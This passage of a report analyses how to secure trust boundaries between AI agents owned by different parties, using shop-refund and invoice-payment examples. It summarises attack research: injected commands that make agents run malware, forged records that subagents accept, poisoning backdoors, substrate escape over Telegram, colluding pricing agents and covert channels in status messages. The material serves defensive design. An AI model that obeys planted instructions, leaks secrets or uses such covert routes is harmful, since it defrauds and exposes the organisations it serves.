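| Federated | Pricing agents collude without communicating | Monitoring of prices across all sellers; automatic suspension | The marketplace, with data that the agreement obliges sellers to share |
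| Open | One party poses as many | A link from each agent to a verified principal | A public identity service, which doesn't yet exist in a widely trusted form |
| Open | A shared tool spreads hidden instructions | Treating tool output as untrusted; signed releases | The deploying organisation for the first; tool publishers and registries for the second |
| Open | An agent copies itself | Limits on spending, computing power and copies | The deploying organisation, for agents within its reach |

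Control moves away from the deploying organisation partly because its logs cover only its own systems, and it can't examine another company's agent or test a copy of it. A price that looks reasonable in one seller's records may be part of a pattern that only the marketplace can detect. Once data or a binding promise has reached another company, the organisation also can't take it back without the recipient's cooperation, a dispute process or a court.

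An organisation that sees the problem may still lack the incentive to act on it. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and others in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. An organisation that tells its own agents to hold back may just leave more for other organisations' agents. A platform can solve this by setting a quota for all members and enforcing it in the infrastructure, where no member's agent can ignore it.

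In an open environment, nobody has the authority to impose a quota or require an identity. Reid and colleagues compare agents with websites, which once had no easy way to get the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, made these certificates nearly universal. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no comparable issuer has appeared, and no single company has much reason to issue identities to agents it doesn't control.

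The deploying organisation keeps some control in every tier. It can limit its agent's tools and spending, and treat all incoming content as untrusted. It can place an enforcement point at either end of any link inside its own domain, but only at its own end of a link to someone else's agent.

A tier indicates who can act but is a poor guide to how much damage a failure would do. An agent that tells strangers a shop's opening hours operates in an open environment and can do little harm. Agents that run a telephone network may be entirely under singular governance, yet their failure could do far more damage.

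### When the customer turns out to be an agent

Reid and colleagues warn that singular governance may be the wrong classification for any system that faces customers or suppliers. The shop designed its email agent and refund agent for human customers and governs every agent it knows of, but a customer may send a personal agent or an AI browser to ask for a refund.

The right tier then depends on what binds the customer. A known customer who has accepted terms of use that also cover their agent falls under federated governance, with the shop setting the rules. A customer who hasn't logged in, or who can't be relied on to keep to the terms, belongs in the open tier. The same service agent might deal with all of these customers in one afternoon.

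This is hard to reconcile with another statement in the framework, that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. The shop didn't choose to deal with agents. A customer chose to use one and may not have told the shop. The two statements are consistent only if the relevant choice is the shop's earlier decision to open a channel that anybody can use. On that reading, a public contact form puts the shop in an open environment from the first day, even if only people have used it so far.

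The safer rule for a shop is to classify a channel by who or what could be using it, because customers may not disclose whether they are people or agents. The shop could offer agents a separate channel, but an undeclared agent could still use the one meant for people. Tests meant to keep software out inconvenience people, and capable agents increasingly pass them.

The difference hardly matters for the refund fraud, because a person can hide an instruction in an email as easily as an agent can, and the software that checks each refund against the order works the same way whoever wrote the request. The difference does affect other risks. A customer's agent might ask the shop's agent to follow a link and continue on a service that the shop doesn't monitor, which Reid and colleagues call *substrate escape*. They cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which a prompt injection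 made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. The control for this risk is a fixed list of services that the shop's agent may contact, and a customer shouldn't be able to add to the list by supplying an address.

Large numbers of customer agents may also act together without any plan. If one seller cuts its price slightly, agents shopping for thousands of people could all switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents leave for the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. Tests with human customers wouldn't reveal this. The shop could test with simulated customers, but the results would depend on its guesses about how other people's agents behave.

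### When a vendor supplies the model

Many organisations don't train the models their agents use. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues say that where a vendor runs the model or the whole agent, the organisation and the vendor are jointly deploying one agent. The vendor doesn't count as the governor of a second agent, so the system can remain under singular governance.

The rule is sensible because the tiers concern interactions between agents, and a model that answers requests from the buyer's harness is a component of the buyer's agent, with no separate task or principal. If every vendor counted as another party, a company's internal help desk would be in the same tier as a marketplace of competing sellers, and the classification would be much less useful. A buyer that runs its own harness also keeps considerable control, since it chooses the tools, sets the permissions and can disconnect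 the model.

The objection is that, by the same test that defines the tiers, the vendor governs an important part of the agent. The vendor can change or withdraw the model, and the buyer may have no say. The department's summary of Reid and colleagues describes singular governance as the power to "specify, inspect, monitor and intervene on every agent as they see fit". A buyer generally can't inspect a closed commercial model in that way.

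Some of the framework's own material supports the objection. The framework states that buying agents from suppliers raises new governance questions, and it lists shared reliance on one model as a risk within singular governance. It also notes that oversight depends on models continuing to reason in language that people can read. Whether they do depends largely on how vendors train them, and the framework describes this as a problem that vendors and developers must solve collectively. Yet it lists this among the open problems of singular governance, the tier in which one organisation supposedly has control over everything.

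A back door in a vendor's model would affect even a help desk whose agents never exchange a message with anyone outside the company, although the framework places back doors under open environments. Reid and colleagues cite Boisvert and others, who poisoned a small fraction of the data used to fine-tune agents. The resulting back doors survived further training and leaked confidential information with over 80% success.

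The footnote is weakest when the vendor runs the whole agent. The buyer may then have no access to the harness, one place it could otherwise have put an enforcement point. The term "jointly deployed" also doesn't specify whether the vendor or the buyer can stop an action, which depends on the contract and the technical setup.

A designer can keep the footnote's classification for links between agents and still record the vendor as a second authority for particular harms. The vendor makes little difference to the risk that two of a bank's internal agents will misunderstand each other. But a trust boundary separates the bank from the vendor when the risk is that an update will change how the agents behave, or that the bank's data will remain on the vendor's machines. The bank's controls for those risks are contract terms, advance notice of updates and its own tests before it switches to a new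 version.

### Whether a federation is one domain or several

In their IETF draft, King and colleagues let a federation agreement create a single trust domain. Reid and colleagues put federations in a separate tier because no single organisation governs a whole federation. The two approaches suit different tasks.

In 2025, 13 banks took part in a trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Suppose the banks used agents for this. Under the IETF draft, a trust domain must define which keys or authorities it accepts as the starting point for checking credentials, which types of credential are sufficient, how issuers renew and revoke them, and what records it needs for an audit. If the banks agreed on all of that, their agents could form one domain, and the software that checks credentials could apply one set of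 rules. If each pair of banks negotiated its own rules, there could be as many as 78 sets. A wide domain therefore makes it easier to establish who is calling and whether to accept the call.

Suppose one bank's agent starts sending false fraud reports. The other 12 banks can reject its credentials, but only its own bank can shut it down, examine its memory or correct its instructions. A diagram with a single domain around all 13 banks would not show this limit. Keeping federation separate, as Reid and colleagues do, is more useful for planning who responds to an incident, who has to take part in tests and who pays for the damage.

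The IETF draft isn't entirely consistent on the point. Its glossary ties the term to the exchange of access tokens "between independently governed domains", and its main diagram gives each domain its own policy authority and credential issuer. Both suit a set of separate domains better than a merged one. If a domain is defined administratively, as one policy under one authority, the banks are 13 domains with an agreement about what may cross between them. A designer could still draw a boundary around the whole federation to show where its credentials are valid, as long as nobody takes it to mean that someone inside can stop every agent.

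### What fails when agents cross ownership boundaries

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that most existing defences depend on the agents having a single owner. The paper is useful because it identifies what that owner had been providing. It is a position paper with no experiments, so the attacks it describes are plausible scenarios, not observed events.

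Ordinary threat modelling starts from a known, stable set of components, but robots from several disaster-response agencies might form a team on the spot and disband an hour later. Scanning each newcomer for malicious code produces false alarms and misses some malicious code, and it doesn't prevent a newcomer from colluding with others after it joins.

A single owner can keep all the logs in one place and have one overseer replay them. Privacy law and commercial secrecy prevent separate companies from sharing all of theirs. If a false statement from company A's agent leads company B's agent to make a bad decision, neither company's records contain the full chain of events. Ko and colleagues add that a model mixes its inputs so thoroughly that labels showing where a fact came from are lost. Majority votes don't solve the problem either, because colluding agents may form the majority.

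Reid and colleagues offer a partial answer for federations, in which each member signs the record of its own agents' actions and a shared identity system joins the records together. A signature shows that the member vouched for the record, which makes it harder for the member to change its account later. But as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

Agents in a single company's system also normally work towards the same goal. By contrast, Ko and colleagues imagine a financial firm's agent and a healthcare firm's agent that each withhold information to favour their owners. The problem may get worse if agents from several organisations keep learning from shared experience. An attacker who corrupts the feedback in one organisation could then change how all the agents behave, and no organisation would see enough of the process to notice.

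In their clearest example, a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its human-resources agent for the name of the best-paid person there. Each answer seems harmless, but together they disclose one person's salary. A filter that judges each reply separately would allow both. Because both agents belong to the same company, however, the company could keep a common record of what it has told each outsider, or refuse questions about a single individual. The problem depends on crossing an ownership boundary only in the harder version, where two companies each hold half of the secret.

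Encryption can also prevent vendors from confirming what their agents wrote. Suppose several vendors' agents process a patient's scans in encrypted form and return a prescription that only the patient can decrypt. The patient could change the dose and tell the pharmacy that the agents wrote it. The vendors couldn't contradict this because they never saw the text. A single operator that could read the prescription could have signed it before returning it.

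Ko and colleagues propose three measurements for each of their seven challenges, such as the share of critical actions whose causes an investigator can reconstruct. An operator could halt the system when a measurement falls below a threshold, and they give 0.9 as an example. They report no values for any real system, so readers can't tell whether 0.9 is hard or easy to reach.

Several of the defences Ko and colleagues propose also assume part of what they say is missing. To stop the salary leak, they suggest a separate model that reads the agents' entire conversation and looks for combinations that break a rule. Some party would have to run that model, and every organisation would have to let it read everything. Like any model, it could also be open to prompt injection. Ko and colleagues also urge a pause in large-scale deployment until protections exist for all seven challenges. Their scenarios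 are good reasons for caution about general-purpose agents that work with strangers, but they don't show that a tightly limited agent has to wait for all seven.

### NIST's planned controls for agents

Official security guidance doesn't yet reflect these distinctions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) describes a project to produce overlays, which are versions of the agency's general catalogue of controls adapted to particular uses. Two of the five proposed uses are single-agent and multi-agent systems. The others cover generative assistants, predictive systems and developers.

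The project had published a concept paper by August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems in January 2026. The project page, as updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposals, with no draft of either. The main change in that update was the name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the new name doesn't indicate a new kind of system.

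The proposed division is also based on the number of agents. A company's internal help desk and a marketplace of rival companies' agents would therefore both count as multi-agent systems. Unless the eventual overlay separates them, it will have to specify controls both for an organisation that can stop every agent and for one that can stop only its own.

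## Whether agents keep a trust boundary by themselves

The easiest way to draw a trust boundary is to describe it to the agents. The shop could tell its refund agent to take orders only from the manager and to treat everything the email agent sends as information. If the refund agent always complied, the shop wouldn't need a separate enforcement point. Several experiments measure how reliably models follow such instructions, with and without special training.

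### The same request from a user, a document and a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's response to a harmful request depends on how the request arrives. The request was to run a hidden program that gave an attacker control of the computer. In the first set-up, a user typed the request to an agent with a command line. In the second, the agent came across it in invisible text in a document while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the command line.

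The researchers tested 18 models released between November 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer versions of most of them. Each model faced six versions of the request, up to three times each. At least one attempt succeeded against 17 models when the request came from the user, 15 when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models resisted the document but obeyed the other agent. One of the Llama models also resisted the user. Five models ran the program for the user even though their reasoning had identified it as malicious.

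The 100% figure is the share of models that were vulnerable, and a model counted as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. The results are similar for the most effective wording on each route, with success rates of 77.8% through the document and 100% through the peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the sender wasn't the only thing that changed. The second agent's only job was to execute what the first one sent it, and the first agent forwarded the bare command without the urgent and manipulative wording that surrounded it in the other set-ups. The second agent may have complied because that was its job, or because the request looked less suspicious. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on unauthorised requests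 at similar rates whoever sent them. The compliance that Lupinacci and colleagues observed is still a warning to designers, who often build agents whose only job is to carry out another agent's instructions.

A smaller test with three of the models reversed the order. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. Attacks from the user and the document could still get the attacker's command executed, because the models attached it to the address. The peer attack failed because the receiving agent copied only the address from the message. When the researchers built the tool on a program that can start other programs, as `find` can, the peer attack worked on all three models again, so the sender mattered less than what input the tool would accept.

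### Newer models refuse orders but accept forged records

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran a related test on current models. They used Claude Code and Codex, coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI in which a main agent can delegate work to subagents. In Claude Code, the main agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and the subagents on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the main agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the subagents on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra.

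The agents used a folder of files to answer 180 questions about fictional events. The folder held the true record and at least one forgery. Each forgery had two visible flaws: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The researchers counted an error when an agent answered correctly from clean files but gave the forger's answer from the poisoned ones.

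Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever the researchers tried them, but forged records, which didn't ask the agent to do anything, often worked. The table gives the number of errors in 180 questions.

| Product and forgery | Main agent reads the files | Cheaper model reads them | Main agent delegates to the cheaper model | Main agent delegates to an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
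| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, notice of correction | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, notice of correction | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

The first three rows support the paper's claim that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent. The last row doesn't, because GPT-5.6 Sol accepted nearly every false correction without help from a weaker model. When the researchers removed the two flaws from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and GPT-5.6 Sol all 180 times. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, an agent can't detect it by reading more carefully. The agent would need information from outside the text, such as who wrote the file.

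Delegation also removed evidence. Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue line every time it read the five forged documents itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the other 84. The warning seems to have helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent every error, and for the archivist's note, warnings were not clearly linked to errors. The researchers had also removed the main agent's file tools, so it couldn't open the record to check. In a code repository, where checking took one search, the attack failed.

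Agents accepted a forged report more often when it arrived as a subagent's result (102 of 120 trials) than when the same wording arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39). Other work has found similar gaps. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 never trusted false data pasted in as text but always trusted the same data when a tool returned it.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

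Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with an *instruction hierarchy*. The system message has the highest priority, followed by the developer, the user and then tools.

The rule starts with every possible response, a set called *B*₀, and works down the ranking. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, then

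*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it in French, the model drops the user's request because the two instructions conflict. If the user only asks for an answer in French, the instructions are compatible and the model follows both. Taken literally, a rule that drops only conflicting instructions would also let through a planted instruction that nothing ranked above it forbade. A shop, for example, would have to anticipate a fraud and prohibit it.

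Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for responses that passed a test. The tasks were simple enough for a short program to check, such as never printing a certain word. A second model attacked GPT-5-Mini by writing a conflicting message, testing it and revising it. On some tasks, the model earned rewards for granting harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise it could have scored well by refusing everything.

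These results are the best evidence here for relying on the model to keep the trust boundary. Across 16 benchmarks, the model obeyed the higher-ranking source in 94.1% of conflicts, up from 84.1%. Its resistance to prompt injections rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science questions didn't change, but the model did slightly worse on ordinary conversation.

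People who could adapt their attacks had more success than the fixed tests suggest. OpenAI paid 127 workers to attack the models and usually offered a $510 bounty per task, shared among those who broke it. They broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. When another copy of the trained model also checked the responses, they broke 7.1%. About one attempt in 500 succeeded with this check in place, but the workers averaged 43 attempts per task. An automated attacker that learned from its failures also became steadily more successful against the trained model.

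The ranking also has no level for other agents. Software connecting two agents might label the email agent's message as a user's request or a tool result before passing it to the refund agent, and the message then gets that label's rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed levels are too few for agents with many sources.

More levels wouldn't settle every case. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a party with the right to direct a task may have no right to change or cancel it. For example, the shop might let its email agent open a refund case but not raise the amount. A model also can't simply ignore the lowest level, because *RAISED* (2026) notes that a tool may legitimately return an instruction, such as a request to enter a confirmation code.

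Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how well models keep to a ranking of instructions when nobody is attacking them. They gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions on harmless matters such as how to format data field names. They kept the wording the same and changed only the order of the instructions, the role that carried them and their labels. They scored about 1.89 million replies.

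When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had been through hierarchy training, followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted at all. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled message from the user, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points.

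The researchers also tried stating the ranking explicitly by giving each instruction a priority number. No model kept even two levels apart in at least 95% of its usable replies. The failures would be hard to spot, since at most 2.9% of the replies that chose between two instructions mentioned a conflict. Larger closed models may do better, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that explaining the hierarchy in the prompt helps little and that models need training to follow it robustly.

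### How much more agents disclose when they trust each other

A boundary also has to control what information leaves. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which one agent holds confidential information and another asks for help. For example, a project manager's agent needs a team's total cost for a budget. The agent with the payroll data should give the total but no individual salaries.

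The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, using four families of models and three software frameworks. They defined two measures:

- The *over-exposure rate* is the share of conversations in which the agent reveals anything beyond the minimum the task requires.
- *Authorisation drift* is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. GPT's rates of 0.05, 0.34 and 0.41 have a mean of 0.267, and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.0243.

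The table gives the results for one framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Over-exposure at low trust | At default trust | At high trust | Authorisation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern the *Trust-Vulnerability Paradox*. The trust that is supposed to help agents cooperate also makes them disclose more. The name of the second measure is misleading, since no permissions change. It measures only how strongly disclosure depends on trust, so a low value doesn't rule out a serious leak. With DeepSeek in the AutoGen framework, the drift was 0.0068, but the agent disclosed too much in 38% of conversations at low trust and 56% at high trust.

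Part of the effect is built into the experiment. Raising the trust level changed how the agents behaved towards each other, but it also made the system check disclosures less strictly and allow more detail. The low-trust figures are more useful to a designer because they show that some agents leak even under the strictest setting.

The claim that trust improves cooperation has weaker support. Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust, but their success figures for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its over-exposure rates, and the main text defines no separate measure of success. The trade-off is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

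Two defences lowered both models' rates at high trust. One split each secret among several agents so that no single agent could reveal all of it, and the other had a guardian agent check replies before they went out. Splitting the secrets cut Llama-3-8B's rate from 71% to 38% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39%, while the guardian agent cut them to 36% and 40%. At low trust, splitting the secrets raised both models' rates, partly because the study counted the extra messages between agents as slight exposure.

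### Permissions that depend on a trust score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes to address the paradox with software outside the model that keeps a trust score for each agent and withdraws permissions when the score falls. The score covers five layers: the reliability of the agent's claims, its behavior, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules.

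Each layer has a test that the agent passes or fails at every step. The software keeps a running total *a* for passes and *b* for failures, and the layer's trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Older results gradually lose weight, and a failure counts *ω* times as much as a pass. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of the tests, its trust settles at

*T* = *ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*)).

With *ω* = 3, an agent that passes 90% of the tests settles at 0.75 and one that passes 30% at about 0.13.

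The software then lowers the trust of any layer that depends on a weaker one. If a layer depends on the reliability of the agent's claims, the software multiplies its trust by 1 − *C*(1 − *T*₁), where *T*₁ is the trust in those claims and *C* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. It combines the five layers in an average that gives the lowest values the most influence, and shifts the weights towards layers that have recently caused harm. Each permission requires a minimum combined score and may also require minimums for particular layers. The software checks these minimums at each step, so an agent whose claims become unreliable loses risky permissions even if it seems cooperative.

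Nipu and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one agent, using random passes and failures instead of a language model. After 80 steps, they cut the pass rate for reliable claims from about 90% to 30% and kept the rate for good behaviour at 93%. The software revoked the permission an average of 3.1 steps later over 400 runs.

Revoking permissions that quickly may also penalize sound agents. By the paper's formula, three steps at the lower pass rate would typically reduce trust in the agent's claims only from 0.75 to about 0.68. If such a small drop triggers revocation, the combined score was probably close to the threshold while the agent was still sound. The paper's results don't include how often a sound agent loses its permissions by mistake.

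A more basic objection is that an agent can earn a good score and then abuse it, as with any reputation. The proposal's proof assumes that the tests are informative, so it covers a compromised agent only if that agent starts to fail at least one test. Even then, if the refund agent's first failure is a fraudulent refund, revoking its permission at the next step doesn't bring the money back.

An agent with no hidden plan can change just as suddenly. Its record shows how it behaved on past inputs, but a single poisoned document can make it behave differently. In the 2025 malware experiment, every model that ran the program from the document also answered the user's question correctly, so a score based on answer quality wouldn't have fallen. An attacker may not need to compromise the trusted agent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attacks that use an agent with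 a low reputation to manipulate one with a high reputation.

Past behaviour is still useful for choosing whom to ask. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. On a harder science test, three of the stronger models scored above 85%, and two small models scored 40–52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are good evidence that models can learn which peers make fewer mistakes, but they don't show that models can predict a deliberate betrayal.

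A designer can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by using a score only to remove permissions. The shop would set a fixed upper limit on what its refund agent may pay, and a poor score would lower that limit. An agent that built up a perfect score over months still could not pay more than the original limit.

### Where to rely on the model

Training and good instructions can't guarantee that agents will never violate a trust boundary, but they can make violations much rarer, which may be enough when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. They also help with harms that are hard to express as a fixed rule, such as a summary that leaves out an important warning.

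In the malware experiment, ordinary software could provide a guarantee for the network tool by accepting only a valid network address and passing it to the program as data, as a parameterised query does. The attacker's extra command would then fail whether it came from a user, a document or a peer agent, and however the model interpreted it. The guarantee would cover only that rule, since the software couldn't tell whether the agent had a good reason to contact the address.

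The designer should also test each model with the tools, role and route for incoming messages that it will have in the finished system. If a model refuses a user's request, that is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request from another agent. The shop should test the refund agent with the email agent under an attacker's control, then set the payment limit assuming that the refund agent will sometimes obey the attacker's instructions.

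## From a list of links to domains and control points

The five tests compare agents two at a time, but an attack can pass through several agents before it does harm. To find such routes, a designer can draw the whole system as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The designer can then use standard graph theory to find which parts would be compromised together and where a check would separate them.

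The method has six steps:

1. List every agent, every store that agents read or write, and every action that needs protection, such as a payment. These are the graph's nodes.
2. Draw an arrow from node *u* to node *v* if *u* can change what *v* reads or does.
3. Mark the guarded links, which agents can use only through an enforcement point, and note which harm each guard prevents.
4. Put two nodes in the same group if each can reach the other along unguarded arrows.
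5. Compare the groups with the lines of ownership.
6. Choose where to add guards or remove links, then repeat step 4.

An arrow points in the direction of influence, which may be opposite to the direction of the request. When an agent fetches a web page, the arrow runs from the page to the agent because the page changes what the agent reads. Permission to read a store therefore adds an arrow from the store to the agent, and permission to write adds one from the agent to the store. An agent that can restart or reconfigure another agent also has an arrow to it, even if the two never exchange a message.

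Graph theorists call the groups in step 4 *strongly connected components*, and textbook algorithms find them quickly even in very large graphs. A "domain" in this sense is a group in which an attacker who controls one member has a route to every other member. Ownership doesn't affect the grouping, so these domains can differ from administrative domains, and step 5 shows the differences.

### A supplier, a ledger and a payment

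A company uses agents to pay its invoices. One supplier also uses an agent, which sends invoices by email and asks about late payments. The company's ledger agent can read the company's private accounts, including what the company pays other suppliers. The table lists the nodes and arrows. None of the arrows has a guard yet.

| Node | Role | Owner | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Supplier's agent: sends invoices and questions by email | Supplier | M |
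| M | Mail agent: reads and answers email | Company | S, N, X |
| X | Extraction agent: turns invoices into proposed payments | Company | N, P |
| L | Ledger agent: reads the private accounts and confirms what is due | Company | N, P |
| N | Shared notes | Company | M, X, L |
| P | Payment agent: prepares instructions for the bank | Company | B |
| B | Payment by the bank | Bank | none |

S and M can reach each other by email. M, X and L all read and write the shared notes, so each of them can reach the other two. These five nodes therefore form one group. No arrow leads back from the payment agent or the bank, so each of those is alone:

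{S, M, X, L, N}, {P}, {B}.

Dividing by ownership would give {S}, {M, X, L, N, P}, {B}. The most important difference is that dividing by links puts the outside supplier in the same group as the company's private ledger, although nobody connected the two directly. A sentence in the supplier's email can reach L when M copies it into the notes, and a figure that L leaves in the notes can reach the supplier when M quotes it in a reply. Both routes use only steps the agents take in their normal work.

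The payment agent, P, has a group to itself, but it isn't safe from the supplier, who can still influence it through M and X. The separate group means only that P can't influence the components that influence it. Someone who took over P could send money to the wrong account but couldn't use P to change the notes. To find out whether an asset is protected from a particular attacker, the designer has to follow the arrows from the attacker to the asset.

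### How many guards the company needs

Two harms matter most to the company. A dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over the supplier's email account, could cause a false payment, which requires a path from S to B. The supplier could also learn what is in the ledger, which requires a path from L to S.

A *cut* is a set of arrows that block every path from a source to a target, and a *minimum cut* is the one with the lowest total cost. A minimum cut counts links, unlike the authority cut, which counts the signers an attacker must compromise. If every guard costs the same, the company needs only one guard between S and B, at either S→M or P→B. It also needs only one between L and S, at either L→N or M→S. A guard at N→M would work too, but it would have to vet everything M reads in the notes, including X's questions about an invoice.

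In a system this small, a person can find the cuts by eye. For larger ones, designers can use the *max-flow/min-cut theorem*, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956. They can treat each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of guarding it, with water flowing from the source to the target. All the water has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed any cut's capacity. According to the theorem, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the cheapest cut. Fast algorithms for finding the largest flow therefore also find the cheapest set of guards.

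If every pipe has a capacity of one, the largest flow equals the largest number of paths, no two of which share an arrow. A reviewer can use this to check a claim that no plan with fewer guards would work. Suppose the company wanted to keep M from influencing the payment agent at all. The paths M→X→P and M→N→L→P share no arrow, so one guard can't block both. Guards at X→P and L→P block every path, so the minimum is two.

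Unequal weights can move the cut. The weight of a guard could reflect the engineering work it needs, the delay it adds and the legitimate traffic it would stop. Suppose a guard has a weight of 20 at S→M, 5 at P→B, 3 at each of X→P and L→P, and more anywhere else. The lowest-weight way to protect the bank account is then a guard at P→B. If the bank's software raises that weight to 8, the cut moves to the two links into the payment agent, X→P and L→P, whose weights total 6. A designer who knows of no reliable check for a link can give it an infinite weight, and the algorithm will avoid it.

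These weights can't represent a check that works only some of the time. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten still leaves the path open, so it doesn't belong in a cut, whatever its weight.

### Choosing the place where a check can be exact

The number of guards gives the company no reason to prefer P→B to S→M. A gateway on the email connection may even look better than either, because a single product would control both arrows between S and M and so address both harms.

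But the gateway would have to judge free text in both directions. It would have to decide whether an email's claim that the supplier has changed banks is true, and whether a price in M's reply came from the ledger. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, 9.5% of indirect injections succeeded even with filters at every agent's boundary, compared with 43% without them.

At P→B, the request consists of a few fixed fields, so ordinary software can check it against records, as with the shop's refunds. The software compares the account number with the one on file for the supplier, and the amount with the purchase order. It should also mark the order as paid, so that a second copy of the same invoice is rejected. The supplier could still charge full price for poor goods, because the guard checks only that a payment matches what the company agreed to pay.

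The guard can be no more reliable than the records it uses. If L can edit the supplier's bank details, the supplier has a route to the guard through M, the notes and L. The supplier file and the purchase orders therefore belong in the graph as nodes, and no member of the supplier's group should be able to write to them. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security firm Pillar Security, similarly argues in a commentary for SC Media that an agent that reconciles invoices could be allowed to read financial records and propose corrections. But changing a vendor's bank details should need separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve a discrepancy.

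A guard at P→B also works wherever the attack begins. A guard at S→M stops only what comes through the supplier's email, so a forged document that reaches X by another route would bypass it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) proves a related result about a game in which a defender tries to interrupt an attacker on the way to an asset. The defender's best strategy is to guard a minimum cut, and on any single path the best place for a spot check is the point nearest the asset.

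For the second harm, the asset is the information in the ledger, and the nearest point is L→N. The company can take away L's permission to write to the notes. This is exact because it leaves no message to judge. The groups then become

{S, M, X, N}, {L}, {P}, {B}.

L can still read the notes, so the supplier could still mislead L into confirming a debt that doesn't exist. The check at P→B covers that harm. But L can no longer put what it knows where M would find it.

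After this change, the supplier can no longer learn from M whether a payment is on its way. The company could restore a narrow link that carries only the words "received", "approved" or "paid" for each invoice. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2015) proves that if all information from a source must pass through a set of channels, called a cut, to reach an observer, the observer can't learn more about the source than those channels disclose. So if only the status crosses the cut, the supplier can learn only the status. The result is useful when models change every few months, because it still holds if the company replaces M or adds agents beyond the cut, provided that the channels in the cut behave as before.

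Even a status can carry a secret if L chooses it. An attacker who controlled L could use the three words as a code and send out an eight-digit figure in 17 updates, since 3¹⁷ is greater than 10⁸. The company can prevent this by having ordinary software derive the status from the ledger.

### What the answer depends on

The result is valid only if the designer has listed every link, every guard makes the right decision, and no agent can bypass a guard. All three assumptions could fail in the invoice system.

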